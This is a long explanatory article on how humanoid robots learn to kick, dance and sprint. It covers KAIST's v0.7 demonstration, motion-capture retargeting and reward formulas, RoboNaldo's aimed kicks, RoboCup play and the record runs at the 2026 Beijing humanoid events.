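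Demonstrations like this are normal in humanoid robotics. In a December 2025 feature, the engineering society IEEE SMC (2025) acknowledged real progress in humanoid hardware and whole-body movement but warned that public milestones often take place "under curated conditions". It added that success in a short demonstration doesn't necessarily carry over to sustained operation, where wear, drift and maintenance begin to matter. So v0.7 has shown agility in a short test, but its endurance is unknown.

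### Who steered, and how the foot found the ball

It is unclear from the press accounts how autonomous the robot was. A person may have steered it with a joystick, as Choe and colleagues did with the hopping leg. In that case, the operator would have decided when to turn and kick. The running would be no less impressive, because the policy would still have to keep the robot upright and place every foot.

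It is also not known whether one policy produced all the movements. HOUND used a single policy to start, sprint and stop, but the one-legged robot needed a separate policy for its flip. James-Rodil reports that the team combined reinforcement learning with data on human movement. Video may not show whether a robot trained this way has a fixed set of movements that an operator selects or a more general controller that can follow movements it has not practised.

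It is unclear whether v0.7 used a camera to find the ball. According to a caption in James-Rodil's article, the robot "tracks and kicks" the ball, which implies that it could sense where the ball was. The article mentions only proprioception, which would not be enough for that. But that passage is about uneven terrain and closely matches what KAIST had said about the legs, so it doesn't rule out a camera. The caption is too weak to count as evidence of one.

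How much sensing the kick required depends on what came just before it. Treat the front of the foot as a rounded surface with a radius of four centimetres and ignore friction. A ball with a radius of 11 centimetres then leaves along the line between the two centres, so if the foot is off to one side by a distance $x$, in centimetres, the ball goes off at an angle of

$$\phi = \arcsin\left(\frac{x}{11 + 4}\right)$$

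A one-centimetre error turns the shot by about four degrees, or 67 centimetres at a distance of ten metres. A five-centimetre error turns it by 19 degrees, or 3.5 metres at the same distance. That shot would still just go in if it were aimed at the centre of a full-size goal, which is 7.32 metres wide. The foot misses the ball if the error is more than 15 centimetres.

If v0.7 was standing still, someone could easily have placed the ball within five centimetres of the right spot, and the robot could have kicked it toward the goal with a fixed movement, without sensing it. A run-up makes this harder because a robot that estimates its position from its joints alone builds up error as it moves. An error of 2 percent of the distance would be 20 centimetres after ten metres, and a sideways error that large is enough to miss the ball entirely. So if v0.7 sprinted ten metres and kicked the ball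 in one unbroken take, then probably either the robot could sense the ball, equipment beside the field was tracking both, or a skilled operator was steering. James-Rodil mentions the sprint and the kick in the same sentence but does not say whether they happened in one take.

Other groups working on soccer robots have been more specific. In *RoboNaldo* (Zhong, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a G1 humanoid from the Chinese company Unitree, trained partly for accuracy, took directed penalty kicks on real grass. *Learning Soccer Skills for Humanoid Robots* (Kong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that chooses among kicking motions according to the ball's position. That robot also kicked on grass and hit a moving ball, which is a particularly useful test because a fixed movement aimed at a marked spot will usually miss. KAIST could answer most of the questions about v0.7's kick by rolling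 the ball toward the robot, or by moving the ball half a metre to one side after the operator had put down the controls.

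## 2025 and 2026: how humanoids learn dancing and kicking from human movement

James-Rodil reported that Park's team trained v0.7 with RL and data on human movement, but the team has not published its training method. Most groups that have published theirs record a person, convert the recording into movement that fits the robot, and train a policy to reproduce it. Roboticists call this motion tracking, because the reward depends on how closely the robot follows a reference movement. KAIST may well have done something similar.

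### From a person's body to a robot's

The most accurate recordings come from optical motion capture, in which cameras follow reflective markers on a suit. Estimating a person's pose from ordinary video with software is cheaper but less reliable, and the feet often seem to slide over the floor. *Movens-Zero* (2026) describes a filter that rejects clips in which the body accelerates horizontally while both feet move quickly over the ground. A real person can't do this, because accelerating requires a foot that grips the ground. The filter should still accept a clean moonwalk, in which one foot is always still.

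The next step is retargeting, which converts the recorded movement into movement that fits the robot's body. Copying the joint angles directly works badly because the robot has different proportions and different joints. Araújo, Ze and colleagues (2025), in *Retargeting Matters*, match the positions and orientations of the main body parts instead. The user pairs parts of the human skeleton with parts of the robot and lines them up in a neutral pose. The software then calculates a target position for each part:

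$$p_{\text{target}} = \frac{h}{h_{\text{ref}}}\left[s_b\,(p_b - p_{\text{root}}) + s_{\text{root}}\,p_{\text{root}}\right]$$

Here $p_b$ is the position of the person's body part, $p_{\text{root}}$ is the position of the pelvis, and $h$ is the person's height. The user chose the scale factors $s_b$ and $s_{\text{root}}$ for a person of height $h_{\text{ref}}$.

Araújo and colleagues trace most of the faults in older methods to how they scale human movement to the robot's size. When a person's pelvis moves forward 40 centimetres over a planted foot, the foot moves back 40 centimetres relative to the pelvis. If the robot's legs are three quarters as long, the software might scale the foot's relative position by 0.75 but leave the path of the pelvis at full size. The foot's target then moves forward by 40 − 0.75 × 40 = 10 centimetres when it should stay still. Scaling both by 0.75 removes the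 slide.

The software then searches for joint angles that bring the robot's parts close to their targets without exceeding the joints' limits. A first pass matches the positions of the hands and feet and the orientation of every part, and a second refines the result using the positions of all the parts. For each frame of the recording, the search starts from the previous frame's solution. Finally, the software shifts the whole movement up or down so that its lowest point touches the floor.

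v0.7 may need less scaling than most robots, because the laboratory based its biped on the proportions of an adult man. Its joint limits and the distribution of its mass would still differ from a person's.

To find out how much retargeting matters, Araújo and colleagues retargeted 21 clips for a Unitree G1 with three methods, added Unitree's own versions, and trained a separate policy on each result. In simulation, the robot could follow 14 of the clips almost every time, whichever version it had learned from. Results varied more on the other seven. On a run with repeated stops and starts, the success rate was 98 percent with the new method and 20 and 17 percent with the two older ones. In one of those older versions, the robot's legs passed through each other. Policies trained on two dances in which the body sank into the floor, by 60 centimetres in one case, failed in all 100 attempts.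 The new method introduced sudden jumps in the waist angle on another dance, which cut the success rate to 51 percent in a second simulator.

A team would probably notice poor retargeting on a soccer field, because the robot has to stop and start often. *ReActor* (2026) retargets movement inside a physics simulation, which prevents limbs from passing through each other, and reports better results than Araújo's method on two humanoids.

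### A reward for copying

A retargeted recording gives positions but no forces. The policy still has to learn which motor commands produce the movement and keep the robot upright. Liao, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *BeyondMimic*, published a widely used way to train it. At each instant, the simulator compares parts of the robot's body with the reference and calculates

$$r = \exp\left(-\frac{\bar e}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

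where $\bar e$ is the average of the squared position errors and $\sigma$ sets the tolerance. RoboNaldo, a soccer system based on this method, compares 14 body parts with a tolerance of 0.3 metres. If every part is 10 centimetres out of place, the reward is

$$r = \exp\left(-\frac{0.1^2}{0.3^2}\right) \approx 0.89$$

If every part is 30 centimetres out, it falls to 0.37. Similar terms score each part's orientation, speed and rate of rotation.

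Liao and colleagues penalise only three things: joints near their limits, jerky commands and collisions between parts of the robot's own body. They don't penalise sliding feet, so a moonwalk needs no special treatment. The slide is in the reference motion, and the policy gets more reward for copying it. Ordinary walking rewards discourage a slipping foot, and this approach is probably the easiest way to avoid that problem.

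Averaging over the whole body suits kicking less well. If 13 parts are exactly right and the kicking foot is 10 centimetres off, the reward is still above 0.99. But by the calculation used for v0.7's kick, a foot 10 centimetres to one side sends the ball off at an angle of about 42 degrees.

An attempt ends early if the robot's torso, hands or feet stray too far from the reference. If every attempt began at the start of a three-minute dance, the policy would get little practice with the final movements. Liao and colleagues therefore start attempts throughout the recording, more often just before points where the robot has recently failed. With this method, policies for three long sequences learned to complete them within 10,000 rounds of training. All three were still failing after 30,000 rounds without it, at a cartwheel, a spinning jump and a balancing pose.

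The simulated physics also varies between attempts. Liao's team changed the friction of the ground, the calibration of the joints and the torso's centre of mass, and gave the robot random pushes. For RoboNaldo, Zhong and colleagues used friction coefficients from 0.3 to 1.6 and a push of up to half a metre per second every one to three seconds. The human recording contains no pushes, so the policy has to learn by trial and error to recover and rejoin the movement.

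Gearing affects this training too. Liao and colleagues choose the stiffness of each joint from its reflected inertia:

$$K_p = I_{\text{reflected}}\,\omega_n^2$$

They set $\omega_n$ to 10 cycles per second, or about 63 radians per second. This rule would give KAIST's hopping leg an ankle stiffness of about 50 newton-metres per radian and a knee stiffness of about 1,460. If each joint were 10 degrees from its target, the ankle would push back with about 9 newton-metres and the knee with about 250. KAIST hasn't said how it sets the stiffness of v0.7's joints. Under this rule, though, low gearing allows softer joints, which absorb impacts better and amplify sensor noise less.

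The last step is transfer to a real robot. Liao and colleagues' G1 performed a moonwalk, out-and-back sprints, two cartwheels in a row and jumps with a full turn, all without external motion-capture cameras. It also repeated a side kick five times in succession. The researchers mention occasional failures caused by errors in the robot's estimate of its own position, but give no success rates for the hardware.

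These results came out in August 2025, seven months before the KAIST video, so making a humanoid moonwalk and sprint did not require a new learning method in 2026. The hardware of v0.7 is more notable. The robot weighs about 75 kilograms, more than twice the weight of the 35-kilogram G1, and runs on motors that the laboratory designed.

### Why copying alone gives a fixed playback

A tracking policy receives the next joint angles in the reference motion, which mainly indicate how far through the motion it should be. It can adjust a step to keep its balance, but nothing leads it to kick earlier or further to the left when the ball moves.

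Zhong and colleagues measured the consequence in simulation. They placed a ball at random within a one-metre square in front of a robot that had learned only to copy a kick. The robot stayed upright in 99.9 percent of attempts but touched the ball in only 28 percent. A second robot, trained with rewards for shooting but no human movement to copy, never touched the ball and always fell. The first robot had learned balance and coordination from the recording, which the second could not learn from the shooting rewards.

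Designers can make the movement adjustable by adding a command to the policy's inputs and a reward for obeying it, as Choe and colleagues did with the hopping leg's speed. But this reward can conflict with the one for imitating the recording. If the person in the recording ran at 3 metres per second and the operator asks for 2, the robot cannot match both speeds, so the designers have to decide how far it may depart from the recording.

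Liao and colleagues tried another way. They collected examples of many tracking policies at work and used them to train a diffusion model, a network that turns random numbers into a plausible plan in a series of small refinements. Each plan covers the robot's movement and its motor commands for the next fraction of a second. During the refinements, the software nudges the plan toward a lower value of

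$$G = \frac{1}{2}\sum_t \lVert v_t - g \rVert^2$$

where $v_t$ is the planned velocity at each time step and $g$ is the velocity set by the joystick. If the joystick asks for 1 metre per second and the plan has the robot moving at 0.6, each time step adds 0.08 to $G$, and the nudge speeds the plan up. Replacing the formula gives the same model a new task, such as walking to a point or avoiding an obstacle.

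In 80 percent of 50 trials, the robot followed a sequence of joystick commands to go forward, go backward and turn. The model ran on a separate computer and relied on motion-capture cameras for the real robot. Steering was therefore much less mature than playback in this system.

For soccer, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Vision-Driven Reactive Soccer Skills for Humanoid Robots*, removed the timetable. They used adversarial motion priors, in which a second network learns to tell recorded human movement from the robot's. The policy earns a reward when its movement passes for human, and other rewards for reaching the ball and scoring. It can therefore choose which step to take and when. The robot also combined movements in ways not in the recordings. When the goal was behind it, for example, it pivoted on one foot and hooked the ball sideways instead of turning all the way round.

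### Atlas and the Ghost Rabona

In late May 2026, Hyundai released a series of short films for the soccer World Cup in which Atlas dribbles, passes and shoots. Boston Dynamics followed with an engineering account on 4 June, according to Hyundai's *The Beautiful Game* (2026).

The films end with a "Ghost Rabona". In a rabona, the kicking leg swings behind the standing leg to reach the ball. The "ghost" is a fake step over the ball just before the kick. Atlas has to move quickly enough for the fake to be convincing, leave the ground, land, and then balance on one leg while the other crosses behind it. A small retargeting error could make the legs collide, because they pass very close to each other.

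Shu and Abe explain in *Can Football Teach a Robot to Move* that Boston Dynamics developed and recorded the move with a soccer player. Roberto Shu, one of the company's engineers, wore the motion-capture suit for some of the drills and basic kicks. The team retargeted the recordings to Atlas and trained policies to imitate them, running thousands of simulations in parallel on cloud computers. Shu and Abe say the robot could go through a year of trial and error in 24 hours this way.

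That figure is hard to interpret. If the year is the total for all the copies and there were 2,000 of them, each simulation ran at less than a fifth of real-time speed:

$$\frac{8{,}760 \text{ hours}}{2{,}000 \text{ copies} \times 24 \text{ hours}} \approx 0.18$$

On the same reading, each of KAIST's 400 copies ran at about 5.5 times real time. Atlas's simulation may be far more demanding, or the year may be a loose comparison. The year is also a rate, not the time the kick took to learn, which was "weeks" of RL according to Hyundai's *School of Football*.

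Almost all of Atlas's skills worked on the real robot on the first try, but Shu, Abe and Hyundai do not say how many times it attempted the Ghost Rabona or how often it fell.

Both companies describe a reward for imitating the player and staying balanced, but neither mentions a reward for where the ball goes or explains how Atlas locates it. The films could therefore show Atlas replaying a fixed motion, with a person placing the ball where the foot will arrive. That would still be an impressive test of the robot's body and balance, but it would not be evidence that Atlas can aim.

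### RoboNaldo learns to aim

For RoboNaldo, Zhong and colleagues took a single side-foot kick from video and retargeted it to a G1 with Araújo's method. In the first of three training stages, the policy only copied the kick, with no ball in the simulation.

In the second stage, the researchers placed a stationary ball at varying positions and rewarded accurate, powerful shots. In the simulator, the foot touches the ball for only about 15 to 25 milliseconds. The policy issues a command every 20 milliseconds, so it has almost no chance to correct a shot during contact and must get the swing right beforehand. If the reward arrives only when the ball reaches the goal, it is hard to tell what was wrong with the swing, because the policy has issued many more commands by then.

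The team therefore calculated the ball's future path as soon as it left the foot. The reward was

$$r = \exp\left(-\frac{d^2}{0.5^2}\right)$$

where $d$ is the predicted distance from the target in metres. Take a target straight ahead on a goal line five metres away. A ball moving forward at 10 metres per second and sideways at 1 will arrive in half a second, half a metre off to the side. It earns 0.37 immediately, and a slightly straighter shot earns more.

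The third stage introduced rolling balls, so the robot had to time its kick. A hand-written program predicts the ball's position up to 0.4 seconds ahead and steers the robot toward it. The program triggers the kick when the ball is about to pass within 25 centimetres of the point where the foot should strike. The reward for copying the human kick weakens as the ball gets close. Within 35 centimetres, the foot-speed term falls to 5 percent of its usual weight and the body-orientation term to 60 percent. This leaves the foot almost free to follow the ball but still strongly rewards the posture that keeps the robot balanced.

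In simulation, the policy put 2 percent of shots from moving balls within half a metre of the target after the second stage and 32 percent after the third. The steering program can be replaced, so a person could direct the robot and trigger the kick without any retraining.

Zhong and colleagues then tested the real robot with targets three metres away. They calculated accuracy only from attempts that launched the ball, but the counts below, worked out from their percentages, cover every attempt.

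| Result on the real G1 | Stationary ball | Ball passed by a person |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 136 | 27 |
| Ball launched | 124 | 20 |
| Within 1 metre of the target | 100 | 14 |
| Within 0.5 metres of the target | 39 | 6 |
| Falls | 0 | 3 |
| Average miss when launched | 0.73 m | 0.86 m |

The robot put 74 percent of its free kicks and 52 percent of its shots from passes within a metre of the target. The best shot landed 17 centimetres away, according to the project page from Zhong and colleagues. The average miss was 0.73 metres, which is not very accurate at this range. With the same angular spread, shots from the penalty spot, 11 metres from the goal, would miss by about 2.7 metres on average. The moving-ball figures come from few trials, and poor passes caused some of the failures.

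The robot carried all its sensors, but it relied on a reflective ball and on printed markers that showed where the target was. The ball's surface showed up brightly to a laser scanner (LiDAR) on the robot's head and an infrared camera on its chest. The LiDAR scanned about ten times a second, so a ball rolling at 3 metres per second moved about 30 centimetres between scans. Software filled the gaps by combining both sensors' readings and assuming the ball moved at a steady speed. The team also tried to find the ball in ordinary colour images, but fast motion blurred it and changes in lighting made detection unreliable.

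### A kick, an accurate shot and a match

Kicking a ball mainly tests a robot's movement, because the ball can sit on a marked spot and the robot needs only to reach it, swing its leg and stay upright. Uncut footage and a count of attempts and falls would be enough to show that a robot can do this reliably. Atlas and v0.7 have both been filmed kicking a ball, but without counts of attempts and falls.

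Hitting a moving ball accurately also depends on perception and timing. Testers have to vary the ball's speed and direction, choose the target beforehand, count the robot's misses, and explain how it senses the ball. RoboNaldo's tests meet most of these conditions, though with a modified ball and only 27 passes.

How accurate a robot's kicks appear can depend heavily on the measure used. Kong and colleagues scored the direction of a shot by the cosine of the angle between the ball's path and the line to the target. Zhong and colleagues point out that a ball can miss by 2.4 metres from five metres away and still score above 90 percent, because the angle is only about 26 degrees and its cosine is 0.90. The score is precise enough to tell a forward kick from a sideways one, but too coarse to judge a shot at goal.

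In a match, the robot also has to find the ball, cope with opponents who push it and block its view, and keep playing without an operator. Evidence that it can do this has to come from records of whole games under known rules, including the scores, the falls and the times people had to step in.

Wang and colleagues have some of this evidence. Their controller ran on the Booster T1, a Chinese humanoid about 1.2 metres tall, as part of a Tsinghua University team's software. The team won two competitions in 2025, scoring 76 goals and conceding 11. One was the adult-size humanoid league at RoboCup, an annual robot soccer tournament. The robots had to play autonomously, and the rules banned LiDAR and multiple cameras, so RoboNaldo's sensors would not have been allowed. The score reflects the whole team's software and the strength of the opposition, but it can't be the result of selective editing,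 as a video can.

The T1 finds the ball with an ordinary camera on its head. In simulation, the raw camera estimate of the ball's position was off by about 34 centimetres in the last second before a kick. The policy used the past second of observations to reduce the error to 19 centimetres, a little less than the length of the robot's foot. When the researchers hid the ball for up to 0.3 seconds before the kick, the robot still made contact more than 90 percent of the time. With longer gaps, it failed to kick in about 40 percent of trials.

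On a real field, the T1 succeeded in about 80 to 90 percent of trials when the ball started near the goal and in 60 to 70 percent when it started further back, with ten trials at each position. But it could kick again if the first shot stayed in play, so these rates can't be compared with RoboNaldo's. Rolling balls were harder. In simulation, the robot scored more than half the time when the ball moved slower than 0.5 metres per second, and less often at higher speeds.

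The policy receives the positions of the ball and the goal but no information about other players, so it cannot decide to pass or mark an opponent. Tsinghua's team nevertheless kept its humanoid title at RoboCup 2026, again with the T1 (Jiang, 2026, *Chinese team defends RoboCup 2026 title*). The event also included the first match between two full teams of 11 humanoids, B-Human from Bremen and HTWK Robots from Leipzig. *First 11 vs 11 humanoid soccer game played at RoboCup 2026* (Smith, 2026) gives no score or count of falls, so the match is better evidence of progress in organisation and hardware than of how well the robots played.

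Tactics can also come from training against an opponent. In September 2026, the American company Skild AI described a policy that learned by playing recent versions of itself, with scoring as its only objective. Over 140 simulated years, it learned to dribble past a defender, shield the ball and tackle, according to Skild AI's *Physical Self-Play* (2026). Drills based on human movement came before the self-play, according to Humanoids Daily's *Skild AI’s S1 Learns Soccer* (2026). Skild then put the policy on a real humanoid and filmed it in a match, but did not report the score or the number of games.

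## 2026: how fast other humanoids run

KAIST's humanoid ran at 3.25 metres per second, a competitive speed for a humanoid when the laboratory announced it in September 2025. Unitree had claimed a record of 3.3 metres per second for its full-size H1 in 2024, according to New Atlas. In August 2026, a humanoid in Beijing ran 100 metres at an average of 11.6 metres per second, faster than any person has run that distance.

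### Two groups, one small robot

*Chasing Autonomy* (Olkin, Compton and colleagues, March 2026) reported a top speed of 3.3 metres per second on a Unitree G1. The G1 is only 132 centimetres tall, according to TechEBlog's *Unitree H1 Humanoid Robot Sprinting Record 10m/s*. The team ran it on a treadmill and outdoors, where it covered hundreds of metres. They also connected the running policy to sensors and planning software that steered the robot around obstacles.

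The researchers started from a recording of one person's running step, from the moment one foot landed to the end of the flight that followed. No recorded step ends exactly as the next begins, so a robot that looped the recording would get a small jolt each time. Instead, the software searched for the movement closest to the recording that the robot could physically perform. The planted foot could not slip, the ground could exert no force during flight, and the robot had to end the step as a mirror image of how it began. The robot can then repeat the step indefinitely, swapping left and right.

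To get slower gaits, the researchers shortened the step but kept its duration the same. If a step lasts 0.35 seconds, for example, it has to cover 1.26 metres at 3.6 metres per second and 0.42 metres at 1.2 metres per second. This gave them a library of gaits between those two speeds, so the policy has a suitable reference for each speed command.

The reward combines the robot's deviations from the reference into a single number, $V$. It is higher when $V$ is small, and it includes a penalty unless

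$$\dot V \le -\lambda V$$

where $\dot V$ is the rate at which $V$ changes and $\lambda$ sets how quickly the robot must recover. With $\lambda$ equal to 2 per second, $V$ has to fall to about 14 percent of its starting value within a second. Control engineers have long used this condition to prove that a system is stable. Here it only shapes the reward, so it guarantees nothing, but the combination of this reward and the gait library worked better than the alternatives the team tried.

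In May 2026, *SPRINT* (Wei, Huang and colleagues) reported a peak speed of 6 metres per second on the same model of robot. The researchers had only 14 seconds of recorded human movement, in five sequences, and the fastest was a run at 3.4 metres per second. To exceed that speed, they trained a network to generate joint movements from waves at the stride frequency and its multiples, up to six times that frequency. Raising the stride frequency produces a faster gait that still resembles the recordings.

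The references suggest that nearly all of the extra speed comes from quicker steps. Between the runs at 2.87 and 3.40 metres per second, a full cycle of two steps lengthens only from 2.11 to 2.15 metres. If the cycle stayed at 2.15 metres, a robot running at 6 metres per second would need to take 5.6 steps per second.

The generated movement isn't enough to keep a real robot upright, so a second network, trained with RL, adds a correction to each joint's target:

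$$q_{\text{target}} = q_{\text{ref}} + \alpha\,a$$

Here $q_{\text{ref}}$ is the generated joint position, $a$ is the correction and $\alpha$ limits its size. The reward also changes with speed. It penalises having both feet in the air at speeds below 1.5 metres per second and having both on the ground at speeds above 3. It also lets the torso lean further forward as the robot speeds up, by up to 24 degrees at 6 metres per second.

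Wei and colleagues report in their abstract that the robot reached its peak speed of 6 metres per second in field experiments, but in their introduction they say this happened in simulation. Because it is not entirely clear which account is correct, the figure is weaker evidence than a timed run over a measured distance.

In *GaitSpan*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) used no human recordings. They ran a finished walking policy at several faster rhythms at once and trained a network to blend the results into jogging and running. Their example covers speed commands only up to 2.2 metres per second, but the method worked on five robot designs, including outdoors.

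### A full-size robot sprints and corners

The robots in those experiments were much smaller than KAIST's. In October, *Push the Limit* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reported results for a humanoid 1.8 metres tall from the Chinese company Noetix Robotics. The robot normally weighs 70 kilograms, but a version lightened to 60 kilograms ran 100 metres on an athletics track in 14 seconds, averaging 7.14 metres per second. The researchers measured the distance with a tape and timed the run from video frames.

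The average is slightly higher than the commanded speed of 7.0 metres per second, which is odd if the time includes a standing start. The robot may already have been moving when the clock started, or it may have run faster than commanded. Rounding could also explain the difference, since a time reported as 14 seconds could be anywhere between 13.5 and 14.5. The average would then be between 6.9 and 7.4 metres per second, still more than twice KAIST's figure.

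The team trained one policy to stand, turn on the spot, walk and run. It used adversarial motion priors, in which a second network scores how human a movement looks, with a separate scoring network for each skill. When a single network scored all four skills, the robot turned on the spot at only 0.08 radians per second instead of the commanded 0.6, because standing still scored as just as human as turning. Training took about 15 hours with 32,768 simulated robots, roughly 80 times as many as the 400 that Park described.

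Cornering needed a different reward. Designers usually compare the torso's rotation rate with the commanded one. But at a sprint the torso twists left and right with every stride, and this twist hides the slower turn that the robot is supposed to make. Huang and colleagues rewarded the direction of travel instead:

$$r = \exp\left(-\frac{e}{0.7^2}\right) - 0.1\,e, \qquad e = 1 - \cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the robot's path and the target direction. An error of 10 degrees earns 0.97, 30 degrees earns 0.75, and 90 degrees earns almost nothing. The path is a steadier signal than the rotation rate because most of the sideways pushes cancel out over a full stride.

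In simulation at 6.5 metres per second, the policy with the new reward ran in a circle with a radius of 24 metres. Given the same command, the policy with the usual reward ran in a circle with a radius of 147 metres. The bends on a standard running track have a radius of about 37 metres, so only the policy with the new reward would have been able to follow them.

The real robot leaned its trunk more than 25 degrees into a turn at a commanded speed of 5.5 metres per second. If its whole body leaned that far and it reached the commanded speed, the relation $\tan\theta = v^2/(rg)$ gives a curve with a radius of only 6.6 metres. The trunk may well have leaned further than the legs, in which case the curve was wider.

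At the highest speed tested on the hardware, this robot's hip and knee joints were using about 99 percent of their available torque, which leaves little in reserve if something pushes it. At 5.5 metres per second in simulation, it recovered from every test push. At 6.5 metres per second, it recovered from only 56 percent of backward pushes and 72 percent of sideways ones.

### Unitree's 10 metres per second

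News reports in April 2026 gave a much higher speed for a modified Unitree H1. All of them relied on Unitree's own measurement. The company released a video of the run on Saturday 11 April. According to NDTV, the caption began "10 m/s!! Unitree Breaks the World Record Again".

Unitree described 10 metres per second as a peak speed. heise online's *Unitree's humanoid H1 robot reaches 10.1 m/s in the 100m sprint* gives the peak as 10.1 metres per second and reports that the company warned of a possible measurement error and gave no time for the full 100 metres. The robot also drifted off its line, which would probably have disqualified it in a race. heise online describes the run as taking place on an ordinary athletics track, and Hu (2026), in *China’s Unitree Sets 10 m/s Humanoid Robot Record; Industry Debates Practicality*, places it at a test event for Beijing's humanoid half marathon.

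Unitree had also modified the robot, removing its head and hands to make it faster, according to eHangzhou's *Unitree's H1 robot runs 10 meters per second* (2026). It still weighed 62 kilograms, compared with 47 for the ordinary H1, presumably because it had more powerful motors.

Several outlets compared the H1's peak speed with Usain Bolt's average of 10.44 metres per second in his 100-metre world record. Bolt's peak in that race was 12.42, according to TechSpot's *Unitree shows off its new Superman robot* (2026), or 19 percent above his average. If the H1's peak were also 19 percent above its average, it would have needed about 11.9 seconds for 100 metres. In August Unitree claimed a peak of 12.66 for a new prototype called Superman, again without a timed race.

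### The races in Beijing

A race is better evidence than a company's video because the distance is fixed and the organisers keep the time. On 19 April, Lightning, a robot from the electronics company Honor, won Beijing's humanoid half marathon in 50 minutes 26 seconds, according to Global Times' *Half-marathon champion robot 'Lightning'* (2026). It averaged 7.0 metres per second over 21.1 kilometres, compared with 6.1 for the human record. The course followed city roads with slopes, sharp bends and manhole covers, according to Li (2026).

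The second World Humanoid Robot Games followed from 22 to 26 August, in Beijing's speed skating oval. Tien Kung Omni, from the Beijing company X-Humanoid, won the 400-metre final for small robots in 45.66 seconds:

$$\frac{400 \text{ m}}{45.66 \text{ s}} \approx 8.8 \text{ m/s}$$

The human record for 400 metres is 43.03 seconds, or 9.3 metres per second, so a runner at record pace would have finished about 23 metres ahead. The company's larger Tien Kung Ultra (also spelled Tiangong) won the 400 metres for large robots in 38.15 seconds, averaging 10.5 metres per second and beating the human record by 4.88 seconds.

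Omni ran with its hands near its face. Global Times' *Robot's viral 'face-covering' sprint at 2nd World Humanoid Robot Games is 'spontaneous'* (2026) reports that the engineers had planned a human arm swing, but RL gradually led to this posture because swinging the arms quickly puts a heavy load on the shoulder motors, which heat up and use more energy. Motion tracking would have discouraged this posture.

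Tien Kung Ultra also won the 100 metres, in 8.64 seconds. It stood upright at the start and accelerated slowly. Iain Hunter, an exercise scientist, estimated that Bolt would have reached the five-metre mark almost two seconds earlier, according to AsiaOne's *China's record robotic strides show the limits of human speed* (2026). The robot made up the time with quick, short steps. When it first beat the human record, in 9.39 seconds, it took more than 50 steps, or at least 5.3 per second, compared with Bolt's 41, or about 4.3 per second.

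Commenting on the race in the same article, Park said that a motor can sit at the joint and turn it, whereas muscles have to pull and extend. The robot's developer credits the improvement since 2025 partly to joints with more torque and speed, according to Beijing News' *开赛两天连超人类纪录！解析天工Ultra如何竞速突围* (2026). The team also tuned the controller for each distance, emphasising acceleration for the 100 metres and bends for longer races.

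The robots' advantage grew over longer distances. *Games close, China's humanoid robots race on* (Zhang, Tao and Sun, 2026) gives the winning time in the 1,500 metres as 2 minutes 21.64 seconds. That averages 10.6 metres per second, slightly faster than in the 400 metres. People run much more slowly over 1,500 metres than over 400 because they tire, but a robot can keep going until its battery runs down or its motors overheat. The slow start also matters less in a longer race.

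Several robots, including the winner, had trouble stopping after the 100-metre final and crashed into a padded barrier, and staff carried almost all of them away on stretchers, according to ABC News' *A robot sprinter shatters a 100-meter record again as sparks fly* (2026). In the relay, which required four robots to pass a baton, only one team completed the race and reached the final. It took 4 minutes 11.44 seconds to cover 4 × 100 metres, averaging 1.6 metres per second, half the speed of KAIST's legs on their treadmill.

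### Why the speeds don't compare directly

| Robot | Size | Speed (m/s) | Type of figure | Surface |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KAIST's legs | 165 cm and 75 kg for the complete robot | 3.25 | Announced top speed | Treadmill, with cables attached |
| G1, Olkin and colleagues | 132 cm, 35 kg | 3.3 | Top speed | Treadmill and outdoor tests |
| G1, Wei and colleagues | 132 cm, 35 kg | 6 | Peak | Field or simulation |
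| Honor Lightning | Full-size | 7.0 | Average over 21.1 km | City roads |
| Noetix humanoid | 180 cm, 60 kg | 7.1 | Average over 100 m | Athletics track |
| Tien Kung Omni | Small group | 8.8 | Average over 400 m | Indoor track |
| Modified Unitree H1 | 178 cm, 62 kg | 10 | Peak, from the manufacturer | Athletics track |
| Tien Kung Ultra | Large group | 11.6 | Average over 100 m | Indoor track |

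Tien Kung Ultra's top speed must have been higher than 11.6 metres per second, because that figure is an average over a race, including the start. KAIST's figure leaves out the start and comes from a treadmill run with cables attached, which may have made running easier.

Some cables also supply power, which saves the weight of a battery and can keep the motors' voltage steady. The H1 carried a 0.86 kilowatt-hour battery. The published accounts of KAIST's treadmill run do not specify whether the legs had their own battery.

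Rules on remote control can also change a robot's official time. The best 100-metre time at the 2025 Games was 21.50 seconds, but heise online reports that the robot took 26.87 seconds and received a credit for running autonomously. The two figures are consistent with a rule that multiplied the time by 0.8. In the 2026 half marathon, the organisers multiplied the times of remote-controlled robots by 1.2. The 2026 Games required full autonomy in every track event except the obstacle races, according to Beijing Youth Daily's *第二届世界人形机器人运动会｜“天工”机器人为何能屡破赛事纪录* (2026). The 26.87-second time is therefore the better baseline for comparing the two years' 100-metre races, and it gives a larger improvement than the official 21.50 seconds does.

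Leg length is easier to correct for. Engineers use the Froude number, which compares speed with the pull of gravity on a leg of a given length:

$$\text{Fr} = \frac{v^2}{gL}$$

Here $v$ is speed, $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity and $L$ is leg length. A Froude number of 1 is the upper limit for walking. Two runners of different sizes with the same Froude number are equally fast for their size.

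If the KAIST biped's legs are as long as the hopping robot's, 84 centimetres, its speed of 3.25 metres per second gives a Froude number of 1.3. If the G1's legs are as long relative to its height as the H1's, they measure about 59 centimetres, and its speed of 3.3 metres per second gives 1.9. So the G1 was running considerably faster for its size, although the two speeds are almost equal. The KAIST biped would need to run at about 3.9 metres per second to match the G1's Froude number, close to the target of 4.0 that the team set in 2025.

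Correcting for leg length makes little difference to the H1's lead over the KAIST humanoid. The H1's legs are 80 centimetres long, so running at 10 metres per second gives it a Froude number of 12.7, about ten times the KAIST robot's. The formula squares the speed, so the H1 ran a little over three times as fast for its size, which is close to the ratio of the raw speeds.

### What set KAIST's robot apart

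The joints may explain part of the gap. The Noetix robot's leg joints have a peak torque of 330 newton-metres and a no-load top speed of 19 radians per second. The knee of KAIST's hopping leg has almost the same torque, 320 newton-metres, but a top speed of 10 radians per second. If the biped uses a similar knee, that knee is about as strong as the Noetix robot's leg joints but geared for slower movement.

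KAIST's robot is meant to climb and carry things, and in the 2025 video its legs went up and down steps without cameras. Huang and colleagues trained their sprinter only on flat, gently sloping and slightly uneven ground, and they expect it to need additional sensors for stairs. KAIST's robot therefore seems to have handled a wider range of terrain, though the laboratory has not published measurements of its climbing.

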